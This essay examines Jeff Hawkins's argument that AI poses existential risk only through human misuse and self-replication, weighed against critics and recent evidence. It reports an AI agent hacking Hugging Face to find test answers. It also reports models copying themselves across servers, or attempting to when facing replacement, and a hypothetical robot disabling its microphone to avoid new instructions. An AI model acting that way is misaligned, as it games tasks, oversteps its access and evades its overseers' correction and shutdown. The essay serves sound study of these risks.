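# Jeff Hawkins on the AI risks he accepts: human misuse and self-replication

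## How Hawkins separates intelligence, motivation and replication

Jeff Hawkins is an American engineer and brain researcher who argues that artificial intelligence, however capable, poses no existential risk by itself. An existential risk here means a risk that humanity dies out or falls permanently under the control of others. He does think that people can use intelligent machines to do great harm, and that anything that copies itself without help, whether a virus or a machine, could threaten the whole species. His argument rests on a theory of the brain, especially the claim that understanding the world and wanting things depend on different parts of the brain.

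Hawkins earned a degree in electrical engineering from Cornell in 1979 and later co-founded two makers of handheld computers, Palm and Handspring, where he designed the PalmPilot and the Treo smartphone. Dementia Researcher traces his interest in the brain to a 1979 article by Francis Crick in *Scientific American*. Hawkins told Guy Kawasaki on the podcast *Remarkable People* that when he applied to do graduate work in MIT's AI lab, the professors there called the brain a messy computer and saw no point in studying it. He founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in 2002 and, in 2005, Numenta, a company that studies the brain in order to build machines on the same principles. More recently he created a non-profit to turn his theory of the brain into working software; *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes its first system, Monty. He has written two books, *On Intelligence* (2004,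 with Sandra Blakeslee) and *A Thousand Brains* (2021). Chapter 11 of the 2021 book contains his argument about existential risk.

### The neocortex as a map

The neocortex is the wrinkled outer sheet of the mammalian brain and takes up about 70% of the human brain's volume. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins calls it the organ of intelligence. By intelligence he means the ability to learn a model of the world, an internal representation of what things are, where they are and how they behave, which a brain can use to predict and plan. This definition doesn't include acting. He told Kawasaki that someone who sits still and listens to a podcast does nothing visible, but their model of the world is changing.

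The book's title refers to how he thinks the neocortex does this. It holds about 150,000 small columns of cells, each learning its own models, and the columns reach a single perception by something like a vote. The columns learn mostly through movement. A person gets to know a house by walking through it and opening doors, and a water bottle by turning the cap.

Drives and emotions come from the old brain, Hawkins's term for everything beneath the neocortex. He illustrates how the two work together with an imagined conversation. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex replies that it knows two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live, and it mentions the tigers calmly. At the word "tiger", the old brain releases chemicals, in effect ordering the neocortex not to cross the field.

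To Hawkins, the neocortex is like a map. The same map can help a general plan an invasion or a merchant plan a trade route. It "has no intent about things", as he put it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*. A machine that copied only the neocortex would be a very good map that updates itself.

### Replication, motivations, intelligence

Near the end of chapter 11, Hawkins asks people who debate AI to distinguish between self-replication, motivation and intelligence. He writes that anything capable of self-replication is dangerous, meaning anything that can copy itself with no outside help. Motivations come either from evolution, which favoured animals whose drives helped them reproduce, or from a designer. He considers intelligence the most benign of the three because it produces neither copies nor drives.

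Evolution connects replication to motivation in Hawkins's account. Things that copy themselves can evolve, and things that evolve can acquire drives that nobody chose. He says a machine that does neither will not suddenly develop a desire to dominate. He applies the same reasoning when critics compare humanity facing smarter machines to indigenous peoples facing invaders with better weapons. He grants that some machines will be smarter and faster than people. But he replies that the invaders came for wealth, fame and dominance, which he counts as old-brain drives, and that most of the deaths came from diseases, which replicate without any intelligence.

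Hawkins held this view well before the book. In a December 2014 blog post, *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*, the venture investor Steve Jurvetson quotes a trade-press report of a talk in which Hawkins said that AI is not inherently dangerous but the ability to self-replicate is. In the same talk, Hawkins said he expected to finish reverse engineering the neocortex in under five years. In June 2016, he and Donna Dubinsky, with whom he founded Palm, Handspring and Numenta, explained why nobody need fear a takeover by machines in the Recode Decode episode *Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, co-founders, Numenta*. When he spoke to Kawasaki about the 2021 book, his forecast had slipped considerably, with truly intelligent machines now a couple of decades away, but he still held the same view of the risk.

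More recently, on Life With Machines' *AI Isn’t Intelligent*, Hawkins called deep learning, the method behind today's AI, fancy pattern matching. He predicted that machines built on the brain's principles will eventually surpass human intelligence. He also discussed artificial general intelligence as a way to preserve knowledge after humanity is gone, on The Trajectory's *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*. His fullest argument about risk is still the one he made in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

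### Claims about brains and claims about engineers

Hawkins's argument rests only partly on neuroscience. He claims that the neocortex models the world, that drives originate elsewhere, and that evolution put them there. Biologists could in principle refute these claims. To conclude that machines will be safe, he also needs several claims about what people will choose to build.

A machine modelled on the neocortex lacks drives only if its builders leave them out. Hawkins told Kawasaki that adding them is possible but "really hard to do", and that "no one's doing that". Such claims about the state of a field go out of date. Hawkins also recognises that builders cannot leave motivation out altogether. He does not want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that the artificial neocortex needs a body, physical or virtual, and some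 built-in sense of what is dangerous or forbidden.

He trusts engineers to do this part well. In chapter 11, he asks why anyone would design a machine that obeys its first instruction and ignores every later one. It would be like a self-driving car that accepts a destination, refuses all further requests and locks the doors. He also trusts institutions, noting that no one person can launch a nuclear missile or control the whole internet, and says people should be as careful with machines. This is reasonable advice, but predicting that people will follow it requires evidence about companies, armies and regulators, which the anatomy of the cortex doesn't provide.

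Hawkins told Kawasaki that no existing machine works on the principles he thinks intelligence requires. If so, the neuroscience half of his case does not apply to existing AI, because the location of drives in the mammalian brain cannot show whether a system with a quite different design will pick up goals during training. His case about those systems then rests only on his claims about engineers.

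### The dispute over the old brain

Many neuroscientists reject the division between old brain and new. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI and credits Hawkins with drawing him to the subject, has summarised their objections. Birds and reptiles have a pallium, which is closely related to the neocortex. This includes the crocodile, Hawkins's example of an animal without a proper neocortex. Tegan McCaslin compared bird and primate brains and found no obvious difference in intelligence at equal numbers of neurons. The thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and hippocampus, all of which Hawkins counts as "old", also contribute to language and reasoning, and the human cerebellum and thalamus grew along with the cortex. Hawkins concedes a little of this. He told Kawasaki that "reptilian brain" is a bit of a misnomer, though he seemed to attribute the term's decline partly to political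 correctness.

Byrnes still thinks Hawkins is "correct in spirit", but he divides the brain by the role each part plays in learning instead of by its evolutionary age. The first group starts out blank and learns over a lifetime. It consists of the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. The second group, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, steers that learning.

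This repair is nearly enough for Hawkins's argument, which requires only a learner and a separate source of value. But the brain also has to remember which kinds of plan have turned out well, so that it can pursue a useful step without retracing all the reasons for it. Byrnes thinks the basal ganglia do at least some of that remembering. In his account, then, part of what a person wants is learned, and probably belongs to the learner rather than to the separate source of value. Hawkins says that motivations evolve or that a designer installs them, and learned wants fit neither description very well.

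### Harris's objection

The writer and podcaster Sam Harris discussed AI risk and the alignment problem with Hawkins in *The Future of Intelligence*, an episode of *Making Sense* released on July 9, 2021. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blog post about the episode, Harris argued that machines that think many times faster than people would become opaque to their makers, who could then stumble into danger in countless ways despite their best efforts.

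Hawkins replied that there is a risk but not an existential one, because people would give the machines only one part of the brain, the neocortex. He said that people who fear an existential threat "don't understand what intelligence is" and project onto machines how humans have treated animals and one another. Someone could put bad things into a computer or a car, he said, but "we don't do that". The blogger was not much reassured, and pointed out that such norms can break down. Hawkins returned to the exchange soon afterwards on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Harris had spoken of his intuition, which Hawkins took to mean that Harris was guessing, while he saw himself as describing a mechanism that he understood and was building.

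That is a fair complaint against anyone who imagines that a clever machine will wake up and resent its servitude, but it does not answer Harris, whose point would hold even for a machine with no human feelings. Hawkins's own theory also gives some reason to doubt that modelling and wanting can be separated so cleanly. If the neocortex learns by moving, something has to choose where to look and what to touch. In conversation Hawkins sometimes says that the neocortex chooses. "When the neocortex wants to do something", he told Kawasaki, it sends a request to the older parts of the brain that control the muscles. His example was holding one's breath, which the neocortex can start and which the old brain ends when oxygen runs short. He may have been speaking loosely, but his book also describes, with approval, how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins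 could write that passage and not see how a machine might thwart the motivations its designers gave it.

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that goals are separate from intelligence, but he thinks this separation creates a problem. If a world model is compatible with any goal, someone has to write the program that judges plans, which is the old brain's role in the story about the tigers. Byrnes assumes that this program must be fairly simple, because one that understood the world would need motivations of its own, which would raise the same problem again. Nobody yet knows how to write a simple program that approves the plans its owners would approve of and no others. For example, a program with the rule that a higher share price is good will approve a plan to hack the stock exchange.

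One could leave out the judge and build only the learner that Hawkins describes. Byrnes liked this idea for a month or two but then became less keen on it, partly because he now tentatively believes that reward teaches a mind how to think, including when to break a problem into pieces and when to give up on a dead end. If he is right, a neocortex without drives may be possible but not competent enough for the work Hawkins has in mind, such as building a habitat on Mars. Byrnes has since revised his introductory series, and the summary accompanying *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists the design of reward functions, the rules that score what a system does, as a research priority.

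### Bad outcomes and existential risk

Hawkins told Fridman that "AI is a dangerous technology" and that people will apply it badly and fail to foresee the results. He disagrees with others only about existential risk, partly because he thinks humans are so good at surviving that killing all of them would be very difficult.

Fridman objected that an engineer can understand exactly how a recommendation algorithm works and still have no idea what it will do to a society once millions of people use it. Hawkins replied that no one can foresee all the uses of a computer, which include writing viruses, but we can rule out a computer ever adding a register, one of its internal components, to itself. The comparison works for hardware but is less convincing for a machine whose whole purpose is to learn, because the critics fear something in the learned content, which changes all the time.

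Hawkins draws the line between existential risks and other harms in two ways. In places he sorts harms by size, so abuses such as propaganda and autonomous weapons are not existential because they would probably not kill everyone. Elsewhere in the same chapter he sorts them by who acts, separating people who do bad things with machines from machines that decide for themselves to wipe people out. The two tests usually give the same answer, but not for a government that used intelligent machines to hold its people down for good. That is ordinary misuse if the test is who acts. By size it could count as existential, since Hawkins names subjugation alongside extinction when he describes the threat that others see in AI.

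## Harm from people who direct intelligent machines

Most of chapter 11 of *A Thousand Brains* is about machines that might turn on people on their own. Hawkins spends only a few paragraphs on misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, though he says he doesn't want to play it down. He writes that people were already using the limited AI of 2021 to track others, influence elections and spread propaganda. He expects these abuses to get worse once machines are truly intelligent, and near the end of the chapter he adds political control to the list.

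Weapons are the case Hawkins calls scary. He imagines drones that deliver weapons instead of food and medicine. Because such drones could act without human supervision, an army could deploy tens of thousands of them, and a few pages later he writes of millions. The worry is sensible, because an army that needs a pilot for every drone can fly only as many drones as it has pilots. Pilots can also refuse an order, although Hawkins doesn't mention this.

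Hawkins writes that, for the most part, a person who used intelligent machines for bad purposes would probably not exterminate humanity.

Hawkins's list leaves out ordinary crime, which is now among the best documented kinds of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, covers scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, as well as cyberattacks by criminals and state-linked groups. These harms are serious for the victims but fall far short of his limit.

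### Elections and propaganda

Election influence is the easiest of these abuses to count, at least in the United States. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, finds AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having its staff check suspicious footage. By May 2026 it had found 33 such ads for that year's midterm elections, backed by about $20 million in spending. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending by early September.

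Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the count for October 11 was 220 videos and $137 million. The group had detected less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns. After the vote, Deck (2026) cited a Poynter figure more than 3,000 times the 2024 total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The true numbers are probably higher, since no federal rule requires a disclaimer and AI footage can be hard to recognise. More than 70% of the videos in the October count had no disclosure.

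The figures for spending and number of ads show how much campaigns used AI, but not how many votes it changed. Much of that use was harmless. An AI-generated handshake that replaces stock footage, for example, doesn't mislead anyone about anything important. Other ads were deceptive, such as one in the Texas Senate race in which Ken Paxton's campaign used AI to show his opponent, James Talarico, taking a crayon to a Bible and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that such ads may influence even voters who recognise them as AI, and that other voters may stop believing anything at all.

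There is better evidence that AI can get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI models tried to change participants' attitudes and behaviour through conversation. The conversations had sizable effects on behaviour, including signing real petitions and giving money to charity. However, the effects on attitudes did not predict the effects on behaviour, so earlier studies that measured only opinions may be a poor guide to what people will do.

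Hawkins was right that this kind of misuse would grow, and nothing here suggests that it could exterminate anyone. But in setting his limit, he doesn't mention permanent subjugation, which these tools could make easier. A government that used machines to track its critics, flood them with propaganda and police them would need fewer human informers and censors, who might change sides. American campaign ads are weak evidence about that danger, because both parties can buy them and voters can still vote the winner out.

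### Weapons

Autonomous weapons already existed when the book came out. That year, a United Nations panel of experts reported that one side in the 2020 fighting in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones. The panel described them as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that the drones had killed anyone on their own, and the manufacturer has said that an operator must approve each attack.

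The war in Ukraine provides much more experience, as both armies have used drones with software that can follow a target through the last part of an attack after jamming has cut the pilot's signal. A person typically still chooses the target. Hawkins's unsupervised swarms would go much further, but jamming gives armies a strong reason to move in that direction, because it is much less effective against a drone that needs no signal.

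His limit is fairly convincing for weapons like these. Someone has to build, charge and transport every drone, so the damage can grow only as fast as the factories and supply lines behind it. Killing the whole species this way would take an enormous industrial effort, which other people would have time to notice and resist. Spreading an infectious disease would not require an effort on that scale.

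### Engineered pathogens

In the introduction to part 3 of the book, Hawkins writes that nuclear weapons and gene editing could let a small number of people kill billions. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2021, he started to say that almost anybody could engineer a virus able to wipe out humanity, then corrected this to "a lot of people". When Fridman said he saw no good way to make money from releasing viruses, Hawkins replied that it would take only some terrorists who wanted to do it and not much money.

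The statement about billions is compatible with his limit, since killing billions would leave billions alive. The podcast statement contradicts the limit, because if many people could wipe out humanity with a virus, a person with bad intentions is an existential risk, whether or not intelligent machines are involved.

The most charitable explanation is that Hawkins treats engineered viruses as a self-replication risk and reserves misuse for things like drones and propaganda. In chapter 11 he says that someone who wanted to kill everybody would do better to design new viruses and bacteria than to build intelligent machines. But an attacker could use AI to help design a pathogen, which would combine both dangers Hawkins accepts. The attacker would supply the motive, the AI would supply some of the knowledge, and the pathogen would copy itself. The AI would have no more intent than Hawkins's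 map, but its help could still determine whether the attack worked.

So whether his limit holds depends partly on how much AI helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which a model trained on biological data designed a significantly modified virus from scratch, though one that infects bacteria, not people. It also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. Turning a design into a working pathogen still takes a lot of practical work, and most of the trials with human participants concern that work.

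### What the trials found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on evidence published before December 2025. By then, leading AI systems matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and one had outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology problems. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. But studies of people using AI gave conflicting results. Earlier ones found little or no benefit, while a more recent one found substantial help with tasks that stood in for weapons work. The report calls for larger studies.

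One was published the same month. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on tasks chosen to represent the work of building a virus. Previous laboratory trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two, with eight and ten participants.

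Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is too small to show that AI had an effect, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a real one. Other results slightly favored the AI group, which did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users had a lower opinion of their models by the end than near the start.

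Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied 57 novices and found that access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a right answer. On one virology test, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. Novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

The gap may exist because laboratory work requires practised manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Other machines might supply some of that skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading AI agents matched or exceeded human experts on tasks that combine biology and software, and a laboratory robot successfully ran a procedure that one model wrote. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and warns that good test scores don't show that anyone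 can carry out a whole experiment.

The evidence is also ageing quickly. The models in the big laboratory trial date from the summer of 2025, and newer trials do not yet provide comparable evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial with novices that compared the company's new model with a rival, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work and its results were not statistically significant, as Reflection acknowledges, and the company has only begun laboratory trials for more capable models. The 2025 result is therefore not a reliable measure of what AI can do for a novice at the end of 2026.

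For the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered what would follow if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is a serious increase, but outbreaks usually fall far short of extinction, and the forecasters were judging a trial that nobody has run.

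The blog post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more for existential risk and will come first, because experts have less left to learn. This seems right, since a trained virologist already has the laboratory skills and can tell when a model is wrong. In tests that Anthropic described in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average for plans written with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. The tests did not include laboratory work. A controlled laboratory trial of experts would be more informative than another trial of beginners, but harder to run safely.

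The trials undermine Hawkins's remark on the podcast, at least if "a lot of people" includes people without training. Most novices with eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and the internet could not complete the core tasks, which were much easier than making a virus that could kill everyone. The limit in his book holds up better as a description of present odds, but it is weaker as a general rule about misuse. It depends on how much skill an attack takes, and AI is reducing the need for at least the part of that skill that can be written down. No trial has tested whether anyone, with or without AI, could make a pathogen that leaves no survivors, and none could do so ethically.

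### Harm that nobody directed

All of these cases involve someone who wants to do harm or manipulate others. In July 2026, however, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling it to. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). The known damage was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets.

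Experts disagreed about how to describe the agent's behaviour. It had been working on a test of hacking ability and was looking for the answers. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that the agent had not run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On this reading, the machine cheated to complete a task that people had set. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, didn't claim that the agent had malicious goals of its own either. But he thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, and said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

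Woodward's reading fits Hawkins's view better, because on that reading people set the goal. The break-in still doesn't count as misuse, since misuse requires someone to intend the harm, and OpenAI's staff intended to measure a skill. The harm didn't come from self-replication either, so it falls under neither of the risks Hawkins accepts.

Hawkins could rightly reply that the Hugging Face break-in was not an existential risk. In chapter 11 he says a machine with a harmful goal would threaten humanity only if it ignored later instructions and had enough resources to defeat every attempt to stop it. The accounts of the break-in describe neither condition. But he also says in that chapter that machines will not develop misaligned goals unless people go to great lengths to give them that ability. In the Hugging Face case, an ordinary test was enough to produce a harmful intermediate aim that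 nobody had chosen. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Stokel-Walker that the test appeared to have been poorly contained and monitored. That is also a problem for Hawkins's argument, which relies heavily on engineers being careful.

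## Why Hawkins fears self-replication, and whether machines could do it

An operator who catches one AI agent misbehaving can shut it down. If the agent has already copied itself, the operator has to find every copy, because any remaining copy can start again. Hawkins writes in chapter 11 that he considers self-replication a far greater threat to humanity than machine intelligence. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that almost all the existential risks people can control revolve around it, and that it left him "scared as hell".

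### From copying to drives

Hawkins never sets out the whole argument in one place, but it goes roughly like this. Something that copies itself multiplies without further work from whoever made or released it. If the copies differ a little and pass their differences on, evolution makes the best copiers more common, along with any drives that help them copy. Machines that evolved this way could end up competing with people for resources even though nobody designed them to.

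One can fear a virus without accepting all of this, since a new pathogen could kill millions of people before it evolved at all. The later steps matter more for machines, because copying could give them the drives that their engineers carefully left out.

Hawkins's historical evidence for the danger of self-replication is that introduced diseases killed more indigenous people than the invaders did directly. He argues that intelligence was therefore not responsible for most of the deaths.

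The germs needed no intelligence to multiply, but people carried smallpox across the Atlantic in ships, seeking the wealth and fame that Hawkins blames for the rest of the conquest. Many historians also argue that war, forced labour and hunger made the epidemics deadlier. The example supports his claim that a mindless replicator can kill more people than an army. It is weaker evidence that replication is the danger and intelligence is not, since the epidemics depended on both.

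Hawkins also writes that the germs had a drive to multiply. A bacterium has no brain, old or new, so its having this drive can only mean that it multiplies. In that sense, every replicator has a drive without needing to evolve one. He must mean something stronger when he says that machines won't develop a desire to dominate anyone.

### What counts as copying without help

Hawkins gave Fridman a strict definition of self-replication: "there's no entity involved other than the entity that's replicating". If people take part, it isn't really self-replication, unless something has duped them into it.

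Read literally, this definition would exclude viruses, which need a living cell's machinery to copy themselves. Hawkins obviously doesn't intend that. He said in the same conversation that replication in nature needs only the thing itself and some resources, so the cell presumably counts as a resource. But chapter 11 also lists computer viruses as dangerous replicators, and they need computers that people have built and supplied with power, so the computer must be a resource too. The definition makes most sense if it means that nobody knowingly helps with the copying.

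The exception for duped humans is important. In 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm reached millions of computers because people opened an email attachment that they took for a love letter. They helped the worm spread without knowing it, so it still counts as self-replicating. An AI system that can hold a conversation or pay freelancers for odd jobs has many more ways to get that kind of help.

### Factories and programs

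Fridman suggested that companies would be tempted to automate production until factories built robots from raw materials, and he mentioned Tesla's ambition to turn raw materials into a finished car within one factory. Hawkins answered that many industries have long wanted this, but that manufacturers depend on huge numbers of suppliers. He also thought the example missed the point, because a car factory does not build other factories.

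A factory that copied itself would need its own complete supply chain, including mines and a source of energy. It would have to produce every machine it contained, and the machines that made those machines. If it still had to buy computer chips from people, it could not copy itself without their help. Hawkins said that nobody would build such a factory in the next hundred years. That is a long time to be confident about, but he is right that the task is huge.

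Software avoids nearly all of this, as Hawkins's own book shows. In chapter 10 he lists cloning as an advantage intelligent machines will have over people. He imagines a school where a construction robot spends years learning about materials and tools before it goes to Mars. Once its teachers are satisfied, they transfer its learned connections into a dozen identical robots, and they could reprogram all of them the next day.

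This is cloning, not self-replication, because people decide to make the copies and supply the robots. But the copying is the same operation whoever starts it. A machine with access to its own learned connections and a suitable computer could make the same copies the teachers make. It wouldn't need a mine or a factory, because people have already built the computers.

If every copy makes another in time T, one original becomes N = 2^(t/T) copies after time t, so reaching 10,000 copies takes a little over 13 doublings. A population of factories that doubled every ten years would need about 133 years after the first one was built. A program that doubled every day would need about 13 days. Hawkins grants in chapter 11 that a rogue team could in theory design machines that wanted to replicate, but he says that none of it would happen quickly, which is true of factories but not of programs.

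The program would then stop spreading if it could reach only 10,000 computers. The formula assumes an endless supply of places to copy to, but software is limited by its access to computers that are powerful enough and poorly guarded. Failed attempts also slow the growth. If each copy made one attempt per round and succeeded a third of the time, the total would grow by a third per round on average, and reaching 10,000 copies would take 32 rounds instead of 13. If defenders also deleted a quarter of the copies after every round, the total would not grow.

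Even 10,000 copies of a program would not be an existential threat merely by existing. A program multiplies inside computers, so it can hurt people only through what those computers control or through people it persuades, whereas a germ harms people by multiplying inside them. Hawkins's examples reflect this difference. He writes that a biological virus could wipe out humanity but that a computer virus could bring down the internet.

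A program also would not evolve just because it spread. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and natural selection cannot act on identical copies. Hawkins's argument that replication leads to drives therefore also requires heritable variation, meaning differences that affect how well the copies spread and that each copy passes on. Most current AI models have fixed connections after training, so a copy starts out the same as the original.

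The machines Hawkins wants to build, by contrast, would go on learning, and a copy would inherit whatever the original had learned. Any learned habit that happened to produce more copies would then become more common. His argument from evolution therefore applies better to these machines than to the systems he dismisses as pattern matching.

### Tests of self-copying

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has a set of tests, called RepliBench, for the skills an AI would need to copy itself, such as buying computing power and passing the identity checks that banks and cloud companies run. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

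The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep access to them. The Institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

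RepliBench gives better evidence that a model can't replicate itself than that it can. The AI Security Institute explains that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to put them together. The tests also simplify the real tasks, using simulated payment services and cloud providers where possible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached a similar conclusion in February. According to the report, models could not reliably complete key steps such as passing identity checks to rent cloud computers, and agents lost track of their progress on long tasks. It described the gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence as large. However, the replication results it charts come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were both about a year old or more by then.

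Identity checks are an obstacle only for a program that rents its computers, not one that breaks into them. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could break into another computer and install a working copy of a model there. The work comes from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, and a larger Qwen model in 9 of 47.

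Claude and GPT models cannot reach their own weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. The larger Qwen model refused 77 out of 124 times, but a determined user could try again.

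The researchers also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a computer in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If every copy had kept copying at that rate without failing, there would have been 10,000 in about 12 hours.

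That would have required 10,000 computers like the ones in the experiment, which each had an expensive data-centre chip and which the researchers had deliberately made easy to break into. Even so, the chain comes close to meeting Hawkins's strict definition if computers count as resources, because nobody helped after the opening prompt and no factory was needed. The Claude results don't meet it, because Claude was installing a different model.

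The AI Security Institute would not count the chain as self-replication, though, because it reserves that term for models that copy themselves without an explicit instruction. Its December report found no evidence that models had attempted this. Air and colleagues told their models to copy themselves, so they tested whether the models could do it, not whether they would do so unprompted. The lack of spontaneous attempts is less reassuring if people with bad intentions can give the instruction.

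In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that smaller models could soon replicate themselves. It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that cheap and freely available models may be months away from spreading by themselves across smart TVs and ovens. Anthropic added that such a replicator would be "challenging to shut down", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

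Anthropic competes with the companies that give such models away, so its warning deserves some caution, but Air and colleagues had already shown the same trend. If the forecast is right, much of the limit on access will disappear. There are billions of household devices, and going from 10,000 copies to 10 billion takes only about 20 more doublings. Many of those devices would be too weak or too well protected, and a model running on an oven could do less damage than one running in a data centre. But owners would have little reason to check their devices for an AI model.

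### Would a machine copy itself unasked?

Hawkins writes that intelligent machines will have neither the ability nor the desire to replicate unless people go to great lengths to provide both. The tests have weakened his claim about ability, because companies trained these models to be generally useful, not to copy themselves. Steven Byrnes disputed the claim about desire in his 2021 review of the book.

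Byrnes relies on instrumental convergence, the idea, usually credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that many different goals give a machine the same reasons to keep running, gain resources and prevent changes to its goals. Copying itself can help with all three. A machine that can plan may work out that a spare copy makes almost any task more likely to succeed, so nobody has to install a desire to replicate.

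Byrnes explains the reasoning with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot wants only to fetch coffee. It sees its owner coming and predicts that the owner will ask for tea instead. If it hears the request, it will start wanting tea and the coffee will never arrive. The part that judges plans still cares only about coffee, so it rejects any plan that involves hearing the request. Switching off its microphone scores well, so the robot does that. Byrnes thinks similar reasoning could lead a machine to copy itself around the internet so that nobody could erase it.

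Byrnes thinks engineers should give the robot a better goal, such as fetching coffee unless someone says otherwise. But he warns that installing a complicated goal may be gradual and error-prone. If most goals lead to self-preservation and copying, skilled and well-meaning people will sometimes build a machine that does both.

Byrnes also considers adding a module that detects when a machine is copying its own code and stops it. This would work like the safety features Hawkins describes, which he compares to a car that brakes for an obstacle even when the driver is pressing the accelerator. But the module, like the program that judges plans, would probably have to be simple. Unlike an obstacle in the road, a much smarter machine with a reason to copy itself would look for a way around the module.

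Byrnes would include the block anyway, especially while a machine is still learning and might do something dangerous by accident. He thinks it would keep working only if the machine also wanted it to, in which case the machine might even repair it. A reader of the review suggested that the part that judges plans could be a trained neural network, which can recognise complicated patterns without having motivations. Byrnes agreed this was possible but didn't know how anyone would train it.

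Hawkins answers that nobody needs to build a machine that accepts one request and ignores the next. He told Fridman that machines will sometimes disobey, as a car does when it brakes by itself, but only because engineers designed them to. This would solve the coffee robot problem if engineers could make a machine accept new instructions as reliably as they can add a brake. Byrnes thinks accepting new instructions is part of the machine's goal, so it is subject to the same errors as the rest of the goal. He and Hawkins disagree about how likely engineers are to succeed, though they agree about what to build.

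Some evidence now favours Byrnes. Air and colleagues cite Meinke and colleagues, who found in 2024 that advanced models sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server when told they would be replaced. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that over half the models they tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. The AI Security Institute could still say it had seen no spontaneous attempts, probably because researchers had created the pressure and provided the access in these tests.

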